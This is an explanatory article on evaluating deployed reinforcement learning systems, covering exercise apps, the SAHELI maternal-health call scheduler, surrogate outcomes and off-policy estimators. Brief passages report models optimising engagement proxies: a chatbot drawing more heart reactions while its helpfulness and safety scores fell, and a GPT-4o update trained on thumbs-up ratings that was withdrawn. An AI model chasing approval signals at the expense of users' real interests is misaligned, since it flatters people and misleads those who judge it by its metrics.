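# Evaluating Deployed Reinforcement Learning Systems: Real-World Outcomes and Feedback Effects

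## What a deployed reinforcement learning system is and what evaluating it means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program makes a series of decisions, receives a numerical score after each, and adjusts its later decisions to raise the score. Its best-known successes were in board games and video games, where a program can play millions of rounds without risk to anyone. Companies then began to use it in the real world. Early industrial examples in the review *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world* (2021) are Google's Loon project, which used it to hold high-altitude balloons in position, and Facebook's Horizon system, which decides when to send users a notification.

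A reinforcement learning system is deployed once its decisions affect real people, machines or markets. Evaluating it means finding out what those effects are. The training score alone is not enough to show this, because developers usually choose it for being quick and easy to record, and it can rise while nothing they care about improves.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

One example of a deployed reinforcement learning system is a phone app that decides each morning whether to send its user a message encouraging exercise. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the statistical problems such systems raise, sets out the standard vocabulary. At each decision time $t$, the app observes a state $S_t$, which is the information it records about the user's situation, such as yesterday's step count, the weather and the number of messages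 already sent this week. It then takes an action $A_t$, which is 1 if it sends a message and 0 if it doesn't. Afterwards it receives a reward $R_t$, perhaps the number of steps the user walks in the next 24 hours. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the state. It is often probabilistic, so the app might send a message with probability 0.8 on a dry day after an inactive one.

A real app of this kind ran inside Google's Fitbit software in 2024. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, called PEARL. The state included age, survey answers and the past week's walking. Each of the twelve actions paired one of six message themes with one of two delivery times. The reward was the relative change in a person's steps over the 24 hours after a message, compared with their usual count for that kind of day.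 If someone who usually walks 5,000 steps walks 5,500 after a message, the reward is 0.1.

Most reinforcement learning aims beyond the next reward, at a weighted sum of all the rewards to come, the discounted return:

$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much weight future rewards get. As a rule of thumb, Gazi and colleagues put the effective planning horizon at $1/(1-\gamma)$ decisions, so a system with $\gamma = 0.9$ plans about ten decisions ahead.

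The choice of $\gamma$ alone can change whether the app should send a message. Suppose a message adds 300 steps today but irritates the user, who then walks 100 fewer steps on each of the next five days. The message is worth 300 steps with $\gamma = 0$ and about 203 with $\gamma = 0.5$, so the app should send it in both cases. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the later losses outweigh the gain and the message is worth about −69 steps, so the app should not send it.

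### Contextual bandits and Markov decision processes

The irritated user belongs in what theorists call a Markov decision process. In this model an action affects the next state as well as the present reward, and the current state and action contain everything from the past that helps to predict what comes next:

$$P(S_{t+1} \mid S_1, A_1, \ldots, S_t, A_t) = P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$$

A contextual bandit is simpler because the action affects only the immediate reward. What the app does today doesn't change tomorrow's state, so the best policy picks the action with the highest expected immediate reward in each state.

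Gazi and colleagues point out that the field confusingly uses these same names for both environments and the algorithms that run in them. The difference matters to an evaluator because a team can run a bandit algorithm on people who do not behave like a bandit environment. PEARL's algorithm, for example, chose each day's message for its immediate reward, although a person who has received sixty daily messages is unlikely to respond as they did on the first day.

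*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) explains why an algorithm that considers only the immediate reward may send too many activity suggestions. Suggestions tend to help at once but do harm later, through habituation and annoyance. The first study of the HeartSteps app, with 37 sedentary adults over 42 days, supported this concern, since the effect of a suggestion on walking shrank the longer people stayed in the study. But an algorithm that also learns long-run effects needs far more data than one person's noisy step counts can supply in three months.

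Their second version of HeartSteps uses an intermediate method. The app tracks a "dosage" for each person. At each decision time, it multiplies the dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent a suggestion since the previous decision time. The team used data from earlier participants to estimate how much a further suggestion would reduce future activity at each dosage. The app sends a suggestion with a probability equal to its current estimate of the probability that the immediate benefit exceeds that reduction, within limits that keep it away from 0 and 1. Setting the reduction to zero turns the method back into a bandit.

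### Four kinds of deployment

Some policies finish learning before deployment. Gazi and colleagues cite the agent that beat champion human drivers at the racing simulator Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation and then ran it as a fixed controller. A fixed policy is the easiest to evaluate because it doesn't change, so observations from different months can all be used to evaluate the same policy. The conditions it runs in can still change, though. HeartSteps moved from sedentary adults in the American Midwest to people with mildly raised blood pressure in the Northwest, and a policy that suited the first group may not suit the second.

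Other teams retrain at intervals. The PEARL team retrained its model every week on the pooled data of everyone receiving its messages, so a participant encountered a different policy in week eight than in week one. Meta retrained the language models behind its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger on a longer cycle. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. Each of those eight went through a seven-day A/B test, a randomized comparison between versions among live users. Seven raised engagement, by as much as 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. With periodic retraining, each result applies to a particular version, and a good week for one version is weak evidence of how the next will perform. A series of seven-day gains also doesn't measure the effect of a year of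 use. Evaluators can instead test the whole retraining routine, as the PEARL trial did when it compared two months of messages under a weekly updated policy with two months of no messages.

In online learning, the policy updates during deployment using the data that the deployment produces. HeartSteps updates each participant's policy separately every night. Two people who start out alike can end up with different policies because one of them happened to take a long walk in the first week. An evaluator can therefore test the learning algorithm, run from a stated starting point for a stated time, rather than a single policy. For this reason, clinical trials often require the team to settle the algorithm's design in advance and keep it unchanged. Gazi and colleagues warn that such algorithms can perform very badly early on, when data are scarce, even if theory guarantees good results in the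 long run. An average over the whole deployment can hide how badly the algorithm served the earliest participants. The analysis also requires special statistical methods, because each action depends on earlier responses.

Language models can also keep learning from their users' reactions after deployment. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) treats the conversation so far as the state, the model's reply as the action, and a thumbs-up as a possible reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer this way. Cursor collects users' responses to the model, converts them into rewards, retrains the model, checks the result on test suites and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B testing, the model's edits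 stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

This arrangement makes evaluation difficult in two ways. The model influences users' reactions and also trains on them, so those reactions are not independent evidence that users are better off. A version that lasts five hours is also replaced long before slow effects could appear. Evaluators can study those effects only for the updating process as a whole, for example by keeping some users on an older model as a holdout group.

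How a system learns is a separate matter from how far its developers have tested it outside the laboratory. For robots, Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a survey that Gazi and colleagues cite, propose a scale of real-world success:

| Level | Where the developers have validated the method |
|---|---|
| 0 | Simulation only |
| 1 | Limited laboratory conditions |
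| 2 | Diverse laboratory conditions |
| 3 | Confined real-world operation |
| 4 | Diverse, representative real-world operation |
| 5 | Commercial products |

Tang and colleagues report that four-legged walking had already reached products from several companies, while reinforcement learning for city driving remained in simulation or confined field tests. They acknowledge that their grading is partly subjective, since many papers describe only a single real-world trial, and that it doesn't account for how hard the task is. A larger gap, for systems that act on people, is that the grading doesn't measure whether those people benefit. A messaging policy reaches Level 5 as soon as a company ships it, even if it annoys every recipient and helps none of them.

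### The counterfactual question

To know what a system achieved, we have to know what would have happened without it. A simple before-and-after comparison can be misleading, as PEARL shows. People who received the algorithm's messages averaged 5,606 steps a day in the month before the study and 6,282 in its first month, a gain of 676. But the control group, which received no messages, also gained 390, rising from 5,660 to 6,050, so more than half of the apparent gain would probably have happened without the messages. Perhaps the volunteers had already decided to walk more, or spring weather helped, as enrolment ran from February to June.

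The difficulty is general. Write $Y_i(1)$ for the steps person $i$ would take with the system and $Y_i(0)$ for the steps the same person would take without it. The effect on that person is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, and nobody can ever observe both terms. Comparing people who chose to use an app with people who did not is no remedy, since the choosers may differ in motivation, health or free time. Randomization solves the problem for averages. If chance alone decides who gets the system, the two groups resemble each other, apart from luck, in everything else, including traits that no one thought to measure. The difference between their averages then estimates the average effect:

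$$E[Y \mid \text{system}] - E[Y \mid \text{no system}] = E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$$

The equation assumes that one person's treatment does not affect other people's outcomes. This assumption is reasonable for exercise messages but often false in a market, where drivers or sellers compete for the same customers.

Chance can still affect the estimate, and researchers use two quantities to describe this. The standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary if researchers repeated the study many times with new participants. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true effect were zero. In PEARL's second month, people who received the algorithm's messages gained 210 more daily steps than the control group, with a standard error of 84 and a p-value of 0.01. Two standard errors either way gives a range of roughly 40 to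 380 steps, so the data fit poorly with an effect of zero but are consistent with a very small one.

"Without the system" can also refer to different alternatives, called comparators. Lee and colleagues compared the algorithm with sending no messages, sending messages chosen at random, and sending messages chosen by a fixed rule from each participant's answers to an initial survey. Only the last two comparisons can show whether the learning contributed anything, because all the messages came from the same library. In the first month the algorithm beat random choice by 218 steps and the fixed rule by 238, both clear differences. In the second month the leads shrank to 147 and 135, each with a p-value of 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The trial gives fair evidence that the whole package got people walking more for two months, but good evidence that the algorithm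 did better than random selection from the same messages only for the first month.

### Reward, outcome and change in the world

An evaluation can test whether the reward rose, whether the outcome improved, and whether the system changed the people or market it acts on. Any one of these can be true without the others.

The reward is the easiest to check because the system already records it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. In a live randomized test, the version with the heaviest weight on this reward drew 28 percent more hearts than the baseline. In offline tests, that version's helpfulness and safety scores fell, a decline that the number of hearts alone would not have revealed.

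An outcome is the result people actually want, measured independently of the reward where possible. Sometimes the outcome is close to the reward. PEARL used steps as both the reward and the measured outcome, but it did not measure better health, the reason for wanting more steps. For Meta's chat characters, engagement was both the training target and the main result of the live tests, which leaves open whether the conversations benefited users. Even a measure that sounds like a benefit may need interpretation. Cursor announced that a new version of Tab, its code-completion model, makes 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one and has a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of work, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The benefit to programmers then comes almost entirely from seeing fewer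 unwanted suggestions, and its size depends on how much those suggestions had disrupted their work.

A system's effects on its surroundings take longest to appear. HeartSteps offers a small example. Its participants responded less and less to suggestions, so the later data came from people whom the earlier messages had already changed. Gilbert and colleagues give a larger example from Los Gatos, California, where navigation apps sent drivers through residential streets as a short cut and so helped to congest them. A randomized comparison between users of such an app could miss this effect completely, because drivers in both groups would sit in the same traffic. A short test can also miss effects that develop slowly. A seven-day test of two chat models shows which one people talk to more that week. If months of such talk change what people want from a conversation, and therefore the data that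 trains the next model, detecting that change requires a comparison lasting months.

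## Choosing the outcome and checking it against the reward

Evaluators have to decide what to measure before they compare a system with anything else. They can start by writing out the causal chain from the system's action, through the reward, to the result people want. For each link, they ask what evidence there is that one step causes the next. The evaluation most needs to test the link with the least evidence.

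LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of a phone app for people with high blood pressure, has a chain of this kind. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes how the app detects that a participant has arrived at a grocery store or restaurant and decides whether to send a notification. The reward is 1 if the participant opens the app within 30 minutes and 0 otherwise. The team hopes that people who open the app will look up low-salt options, choose them, and consume less sodium over the following months, but the algorithm observes only whether they open the app. The weakest link is between opening the app and choosing different food, because a phone cannot detect what someone buys. The team considered asking participants on the spot, but judged that the questions would be a burden, that many would go unanswered, and that the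 answers might not reflect behaviour accurately.

The primary outcome, the measure that the main conclusion will rest on, should come after the least certain step between the reward and the intended benefit. In LowSalt4Life 2, it is dietary sodium, which the team compares between people who have the app with notifications and people who have it without them. Guardrail measures track problems that might arise in the meantime. For a similar app, a team could track how many people turn off notifications and decide in advance what number would lead it to change the system.

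The measurement date matters too. Gonzalez and colleagues expect app opening to be a good proxy in the first months, while choosing low-salt food is still unfamiliar. By the final month, participants who have formed the habit may no longer need the app. They would then open it less because the outcome had improved, and an algorithm rewarded for openings might send them too few reminders.

### When a proxy can stand in for an outcome

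A proxy can fail in two ways. It may lack construct validity, meaning that it does not measure the concept it is meant to measure. Or it may measure the concept well enough, but a system can raise the proxy without improving the later outcome.

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang set out conditions for avoiding the latter failure in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). Let $W$ be 1 for people who receive the system and 0 for the rest, $S$ a set of short-term measures, $X$ background characteristics, and $Y$ the long-term outcome. An older dataset that contains both $S$ and $Y$ gives a prediction rule, the surrogate index:

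$$h(S, X) = E[Y \mid S, X]$$

The evaluator then runs a short randomized trial, computes $h$ for each participant from the short-term measures, and compares the averages:

$$\hat{\tau} = E[h(S,X) \mid W=1] - E[h(S,X) \mid W=0]$$

This equals the long-term effect if treatment is randomized and two other conditions hold. Surrogacy requires that, among people with the same $S$ and $X$, knowing who was treated does not help predict $Y$. Comparability requires that $S$ and $X$ predict $Y$ in the same way in the trial population as in the older data. In a Californian job-training experiment, the four economists found that employment over the first year and a half predicted the programme's effect over nine years.

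Surrogacy fails if the treatment affects the outcome other than through the proxy. For example, a health worker who phones a mother to encourage her to listen to recorded advice may also persuade her during the call to take her calcium tablets. Surrogacy also fails if an unmeasured trait affects both the proxy and the outcome. If conscientious mothers both listen more and take more tablets, the older data would exaggerate what extra listening achieves. Comparability fails when the meaning of the proxy changes, as it might for app openings in the last month of LowSalt4Life 2.

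Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the algorithm searches for whatever raises the proxy. Data collected before the proxy was a target can therefore be a poor guide to how well it tracks the outcome once the algorithm is optimizing it. A well-known example is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which was trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and later withdrawn.

Kilkari, an Indian programme that sends families weekly recorded calls about maternal and child health, shows that good listening figures do not guarantee the intended result. In *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program*, LeFevre, Shah and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 5,095 pregnant women in Madhya Pradesh to receive up to 72 of these calls or none. Of the women assigned to the calls, 65 percent heard at least half the content of the calls they answered. Exclusive breastfeeding,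 the primary outcome, was 1.04 times as common among women assigned to the calls as among those assigned to none, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.23. Use of modern reversible contraception rose by 3.7 percentage points. An evaluation based on listening figures alone would have missed that the calls improved contraceptive use but had no detectable effect on breastfeeding.

### SAHELI and the restless bandit

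SAHELI, a system that scheduled health workers' phone calls to mothers in India, is one of the few deployed systems whose developers have tested both the reward and a later outcome. It served mMitra, a programme run by the nonprofit ARMMAN that sends women recorded health messages through pregnancy and the baby's first year. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of the five-year project, reports that about 22 percent of women drop out within three months. A call from a health worker can bring a woman back, but the staff can make only a few hundred calls a week for thousands of women. SAHELI chose whom to call from April 2022, and it served more than 350,000 mothers.

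The developers modelled the problem as a restless multi-armed bandit. Each woman is an "arm", a name taken from slot machines, and each week she is in one of two states. She is engaging ($s=1$) if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and not engaging ($s=0$) otherwise. The reward is $s$. The arms are "restless" because a woman's state can change whether or not anyone phones her. Each woman has her own small Markov decision process, and the shared budget of $K$ calls a week links these processes.

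Finding the best schedule for thousands of women at once is computationally hopeless, so SAHELI uses a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. Imagine paying the planner a subsidy $\lambda$ for leaving a woman uncalled. Her Whittle index is the smallest subsidy that makes calling and not calling equally attractive:

$$W(s) = \inf\{\lambda : Q_\lambda(s, \text{no call}) = Q_\lambda(s, \text{call})\}$$

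Here $Q_\lambda$ is the expected discounted total of future rewards and subsidies after each choice. Every week the system ranks the women by index, and health workers phone the top $K$.

A simplified case shows what the index favours. Suppose a call helps only women who have stopped listening. Write $p$ for the probability that such a woman resumes next week on her own, $a$ for the probability that she resumes after a call, and $q$ for the probability that a listening woman continues. The index of a woman who has stopped then works out as

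$$W(0) = \frac{\gamma(a-p)}{1-\gamma(q-p)}$$

When $\gamma = 0.9$ and $q = 0.9$, two women can have different indices even if a call raises each one's chance of resuming by 0.3. The index is 0.96 for a woman whose chance rises from 0.1 to 0.4, but only 0.42 for a second woman whose chance rises from 0.5 to 0.8, because the second woman would probably have come back soon without a call.

The developers have to estimate these probabilities from past data. Two-stage learning trains a model to predict them as accurately as possible and then computes the indices. Decision-focused learning trains the same model to maximize the listening that the resulting schedule would produce. The developers estimate that listening by off-policy evaluation on past records. Decision-focused learning can tolerate prediction errors that would not change who gets a call.

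ARMMAN's own staff had doubts about whether listening was the right thing to maximize. In interviews for *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024), they said that the system gave similar priority to mothers at very different levels of risk. A week of listening earned the same reward for every mother, although better-off mothers had other sources of help. The messages also repeat some of their content, so hearing every message matters less than hearing each topic once.

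Jain and colleagues tried the obvious fix, rewriting the reward by hand, in simulation. They gave low-risk mothers a flat reward of 0.3 in either state, so that calling them would gain nothing. Calls moved to the high-risk group, but 388 of its 597 mothers then had no chance of ever receiving one. When the team instead learned a reward from the staff's instructions about how to move calls between groups, only 7 had no chance. The distribution of calls across risk groups is therefore a sensible guardrail measure for a system like SAHELI, even when total listening is rising.

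The listening record also has a construct validity problem, because a log can register a message as heard when the mother never heard it. *Effects of an mHealth voice message service (mMitra) on maternal health knowledge* (Murthy, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2020), an earlier trial of the voice messages themselves, found that 12 percent of the women assigned to the messages did not report receiving them. According to call logs, about half of the calls to these women went unanswered and relatives answered the rest.

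### The engagement trials

*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) reports a seven-week pilot in which 23,003 women were randomly divided into three groups. Health workers called no one in the first group. In the second, they called about 225 women a week from the top of the Whittle ranking. In the third, they called the same number in order of enrolment, a rule called round robin.

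The team measured "engagement drops" by counting each week how many fewer women in a group were listening than at the start, then adding up the weekly counts. A wowho stopped listening for five weeks therefore contributed five drops. The group without calls had 1,944 drops. The restless bandit group had 622 fewer (32 percent, p=0.044), and the round robin group had 101 fewer (5 percent, p=0.74).

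The 32 percent is relative to the decline in listening, which makes the effect sound larger than it is. The 622 prevented drops come to about 0.08 extra weeks of listening for each of the 7,668 women in the group, or roughly 0.4 of a week per phone call. That may still be worthwhile for a charity that will make the calls anyway, and for such a charity the comparison with round robin matters most. The restless bandit group had 28 percent fewer drops than the round robin group (p = 0.098). Mate and colleagues count this as significant because they use a threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. The result is suggestive evidence that choosing the right women mattered.

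The next trial compared decision-focused learning with two-stage learning. Verma and colleagues report that it had 9,000 women in three equal groups, and that health workers phoned 300 women a week for six weeks in each of two groups, one for each method. The third group received no calls and had 1,765 engagement drops. Compared with that group, decision-focused learning prevented 560 drops, or 31 percent, and two-stage learning prevented 181, or 10 percent.

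*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the trial and found weaker support for these figures. Standard tests assume participants are independent, but whether one woman gets a call depends on how the others rank. Women who never received a call also add noise to a comparison of whole groups. The reanalysis therefore compared the women health workers phoned with the women in the control group the algorithm would have selected. Over the trial's original ten weeks, it could not establish a positive average effect for two-stage learning, and for decision-focused learning the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval was around zero.

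The evidence was clearer for women who received their calls in the first weeks. This makes sense, because the algorithm starts with the women it predicts will benefit most, and by the end it had sent calls to 60 percent of each group. When Boehmer and colleagues followed listening for 25 weeks instead of ten, the intervals widened, but the estimates rose enough that they could establish effects up to 50 percent larger for some groups. The benefit of a call seems to last beyond ten weeks, so a ten-week trial misses part of it.

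### The surveys of health behaviour

The increase in listening shows that SAHELI raised its reward. For health to improve, listening must also increase knowledge, knowledge must change behaviour, and the changed behaviour must improve health. An earlier trial by Murthy and colleagues gave reason to worry about these links. It assigned 1,516 women to receive mMitra's messages and 500 to receive none, and compared 22 health practices. Women who received the messages did better on four, including giving birth in hospital, and worse on two. The trial found no clear effect on taking calcium (odds ratio 1.22, 95 percent interval 0.94 to 1.57) or iron (0.91, 0.71 to 1.15) during pregnancy. If the whole series of messages had no detectable effect on taking supplements, a modest increase in listening is unlikely to have a large effect.

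The SAHELI team's first attempt to measure behaviour was inconclusive. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues, 2024) found that a health worker's call added about 7 seconds of listening to each of the next 12 messages, a total of 89 seconds. Interviewers then phoned 6,448 women from the treatment and control groups, reached 3,376, and asked them 20 questions about health and the programme. The team concentrated on comparing 218 women whose listening had risen relative to others after the call with matched women from the control group. The difference in total score had a p-value of 0.13, even though the selection favoured the system by keeping women for whom the call had apparently worked without requiring a similar improvement from the controls.

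The follow-up, *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025), enrolled 34,453 women in three cohorts. It again compared women who received calls with women in the control group whom the algorithm would have selected, this time pairing women with nearly equal Whittle indices. The interviewers did not know which group each woman was in, and ARMMAN had rewritten the questions to make them less ambiguous. The scores below, from the first two cohorts, are the shares of women who gave the answer the team was looking for.

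| Answer | Control | Received a call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes calcium after delivery | 0.244 | 0.306 | 0.041 |
| Takes iron after delivery | 0.234 | 0.283 | 0.098 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more at birth | 0.766 | 0.836 | 0.008 |
| Knew the baby's birth weight | 0.991 | 0.993 | 1.00 |
| Took the recommended calcium during pregnancy | 0.836 | 0.834 | 0.99 |
| Could name the tablet that strengthens bones | 0.494 | 0.497 | 0.98 |
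| Said a baby should be fed at night | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.10 |

Dasgupta and colleagues present calcium, iron and birth weight as the three statistically significant improvements, and Verma and colleagues repeat this. The iron result, with a p-value of 0.098, does not meet the usual standard. Night feeding has nearly the same p-value, and there the women who received calls did slightly worse. If the iron result counts as an improvement, the night-feeding result should count as evidence that the calls made mothers less likely to feed their babies at night.

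The birth weight result comes from an item that measures how heavy the babies were, according to their mothers, although both papers interpret it as showing that more mothers knew their baby's weight. Almost every mother in both groups knew the weight. The groups differed on a question that gave credit for a reported weight of at least 2.5 kilograms, the usual cut-off for low birth weight, so a mother who correctly reported 2.3 kilograms scored zero. The item therefore has poor construct validity as a measure of knowledge. If the difference is real, it would be more important than a gain in knowledge, since it would mean fewer underweight babies, but that would need checking against hospital records.

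The calcium result is the most straightforward of the three, but it is fragile. Dasgupta and colleagues report results for 22 questions. If the calls had no effect on any of them and the answers were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 68 percent, and the chance of two or more about 30 percent. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0023, and none of the results meets it. Verma and colleagues describe the study as focused on iron and calcium, which would leave only two tests and a threshold of 0.025. The calcium result does not meet that threshold either. The third cohort also showed no significant difference between the groups. The team suggests that its members already listened more, so they had less to gain. This is plausible, but the team arrived at the explanation after seeing the data, so it does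 not justify leaving a third of the study out of the main result.

The survey may also have compared women who already differed in their interest in health advice. Interviewers phoned 3,024 women and completed 1,554 interviews (51 percent), with similar completion rates in the two groups. But among the women selected for health worker calls, the team surveyed only those who had answered, 3,469 of 4,495 before further exclusions. It could not apply the same filter to the control group, because those women received no such calls. Women who answer a health worker's call may be more interested in health advice than those who don't. Matching on the Whittle index does not remove this difference, because the algorithm computes the index before anyone answers. Women in both groups had to answer the survey call to be interviewed, which probably reduces the difference without eliminating it.

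The women's answers are also uncertain. In the trial by Murthy and colleagues, 96 percent of women said they had received a tetanus injection, but only 25 percent of their health cards recorded one. More than 67 percent said they took calcium, but no card recorded a prescription for it. The cards were too incomplete to show whether the women's answers were right. In the SAHELI survey, a woman who had recently spoken to a health worker might be more willing to say that she takes her tablets, whether or not she does, and blinding the interviewers does not prevent this.

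### What each result supports

The engagement trials provide fairly firm evidence that the women SAHELI selected listened more after health workers phoned them than they would have without a call. The evidence that SAHELI chose better than a simple rota is weaker.

The behaviour survey supports a much more tentative claim. Among women who could be reached by phone, those who had received a call from a health worker were about 6 percentage points more likely to say they were taking calcium after giving birth, but chance or selection could explain the difference. The study cannot show that increased engagement "translates directly into" better health behaviour, as Verma and colleagues write, because the conversation with the health worker might have changed behaviour without any extra listening. The women who received calls were no better at naming the tablets, which is evidence against their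 having learned more from the messages. The survey also cannot show that the algorithm's choice of women improved behaviour, because no group in that study received calls by rota.

A stronger study would name calcium use as its primary outcome in advance, include every cohort, and add a group that receives calls by rota. It would follow up women whether or not they answered the health worker, and check their answers with tablet counts or blood tests. Existing records are unlikely to be enough. The earlier mMitra trial had chosen anaemia as its primary outcome and planned to read haemoglobin levels from the women's health cards. *The Elusive Path Toward Measuring Health Outcomes* (Mechael, Kaonga and colleagues, 2019) reports that only 24 percent of the cards in the control group and 34 percent in the group with messages contained a haemoglobin reading, so the team could not assess its primary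 outcome. The cards had seemed a reliable source because women needed them to claim a government payment.

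## Judging a policy from past data before it is used

Off-policy evaluation uses past records to estimate how well a new policy would have done, before a team tries it on anyone. The SAHELI team also used it inside its training method. A hospital or company can use it to compare hundreds of candidate policies without putting anyone at risk. The estimate is difficult because the records show only what followed the actions people actually took, and a new policy would often have acted differently.

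### Three estimators for a single decision

Suppose an exercise app has logged 1,000 decisions about whether to send a message. Its old policy sent one with probability 0.2, so it sent 200 messages and sent nothing the other 800 times. The average reward was 0.30 after a message and 0.20 without one, or 0.22 overall. The team wants to know the average reward under a new policy that sends a message with probability 0.8.

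Importance sampling gives each logged decision more or less weight according to how much more often the new policy would have made it. Write $\mu(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the old policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the same probability under the new one. The weights and the estimate are

$$w_i = \frac{\pi(A_i \mid S_i)}{\mu(A_i \mid S_i)}, \qquad \hat{V}_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i$$

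Each message gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each silence a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the estimate is

$$\frac{200 \times 4 \times 0.30 + 800 \times 0.25 \times 0.20}{1000} = 0.28$$

Lecture notes from the University of Washington prove that this estimator is unbiased, which means that its errors would average out to zero over many logs. In any one log the error can still be large. Here 200 decisions carry four fifths of the total weight, so the estimate is noisier than the figure of 1,000 suggests. The effective sample size expresses this loss:

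$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{200 \times 16 + 800 \times 0.0625} \approx 308$$

The log contains roughly as much information about the new policy as 308 decisions made by that policy itself.

The direct method uses no weights. It fits a model $\hat{q}(s,a)$ that predicts the reward of each action in each state, then averages the predictions over the actions the new policy would take:

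$$\hat{V}_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a \mid S_i)\,\hat{q}(S_i,a)$$

If the model predicts the two observed averages, the result is again 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.28. This estimate is less noisy than one from importance sampling, but any error in the model affects it. *Offline Policy Evaluation Using the Command Line*, a guide to the machine learning program Vowpal Wabbit, explains that such errors are likely because a working system mostly takes good actions, so the log has few examples from which a model could learn what the other actions do.

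The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses importance weights to correct the model's errors on the logged decisions:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}} = \hat{V}_{\text{DM}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\left(R_i - \hat{q}(S_i,A_i)\right)$$

Suppose the model wrongly predicts a reward of 0.40 after a message, so the direct method gives 0.36. Rewards after the 200 logged messages fall short of the prediction by 0.10 on average. With a weight of 4, these errors give a correction of −0.08, which brings the estimate back to 0.28. The estimate fails only when both the model and the team's figures for the old policy's probabilities are wrong. If only the probabilities are wrong, the model's errors average zero, so the wrong weights do no harm.

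### Overlap and unmeasured confounding

All three estimators need overlap, which means that in each state, the old policy must sometimes have taken every action the new policy might take there. If the old app never sent messages on rainy days, its log has no data on the effect of sending one then, and a model can only predict that effect by extrapolating from dry days.

These estimators also need the recorded state to include everything that influenced both the action and the reward. For example, a drug might lower the death rate of very ill patients from 50 to 40 percent and that of milder cases from 10 to 8 percent. If the two groups are equally large and doctors give the drug to 90 percent of the very ill and 10 percent of the rest, 37 percent of treated patients and 14 percent of untreated patients will die, although the drug helps both groups. An estimator can correct for this if the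 data include how ill each patient was. Otherwise, it will rate withholding the drug as the better policy. The doubly robust estimator doesn't solve this problem, because an unrecorded cause biases both its model and its weights.

An app that chooses at random and records its own probabilities meets both conditions by design, provided it gives every action some chance. HeartSteps does this by keeping its sending probabilities away from 0 and 1. A hospital database does not meet the conditions by design, because doctors choose treatments for reasons that may never reach the chart. Nobody records how likely each choice was, so researchers have to estimate $\mu$ from the doctors' past behaviour. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) stresses that no statistical test can confirm that the chart holds every important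 reason, so clinicians have to judge whether it does.

### Why long sequences are hard

When a policy makes several decisions about the same person, importance sampling multiplies the weights of all of them:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(A_t \mid S_t)}{\mu(A_t \mid S_t)}$$

Suppose the app's log holds 1,000 sequences of ten decisions each, with the same probabilities as before. The average squared weight is 3.25 for one decision and $3.25^{10}$, about 131,000, for ten. Dividing 1,000 by 131,000 gives an effective sample size of about 0.008. Two thirds of the sequences that the new policy would produce contain eight or more messages. Under the old policy, such a sequence occurs about once in 13,000 sequences, so a log of 1,000 will probably contain none. When applied to an actual log, the formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ never gives a value below one, so a team that uses it should also check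 whether the log contains the kinds of sequence the new policy would mostly produce.

Researchers have two common ways to limit the damage. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which accepts some bias for much less noise. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) extends the direct method to sequences. It uses repeated regression on the log to find a function $Q$ that satisfies

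$$Q(s,a) = E\Big[R_t + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid S_{t+1})\, Q(S_{t+1},a') \,\Big|\, S_t=s, A_t=a\Big]$$

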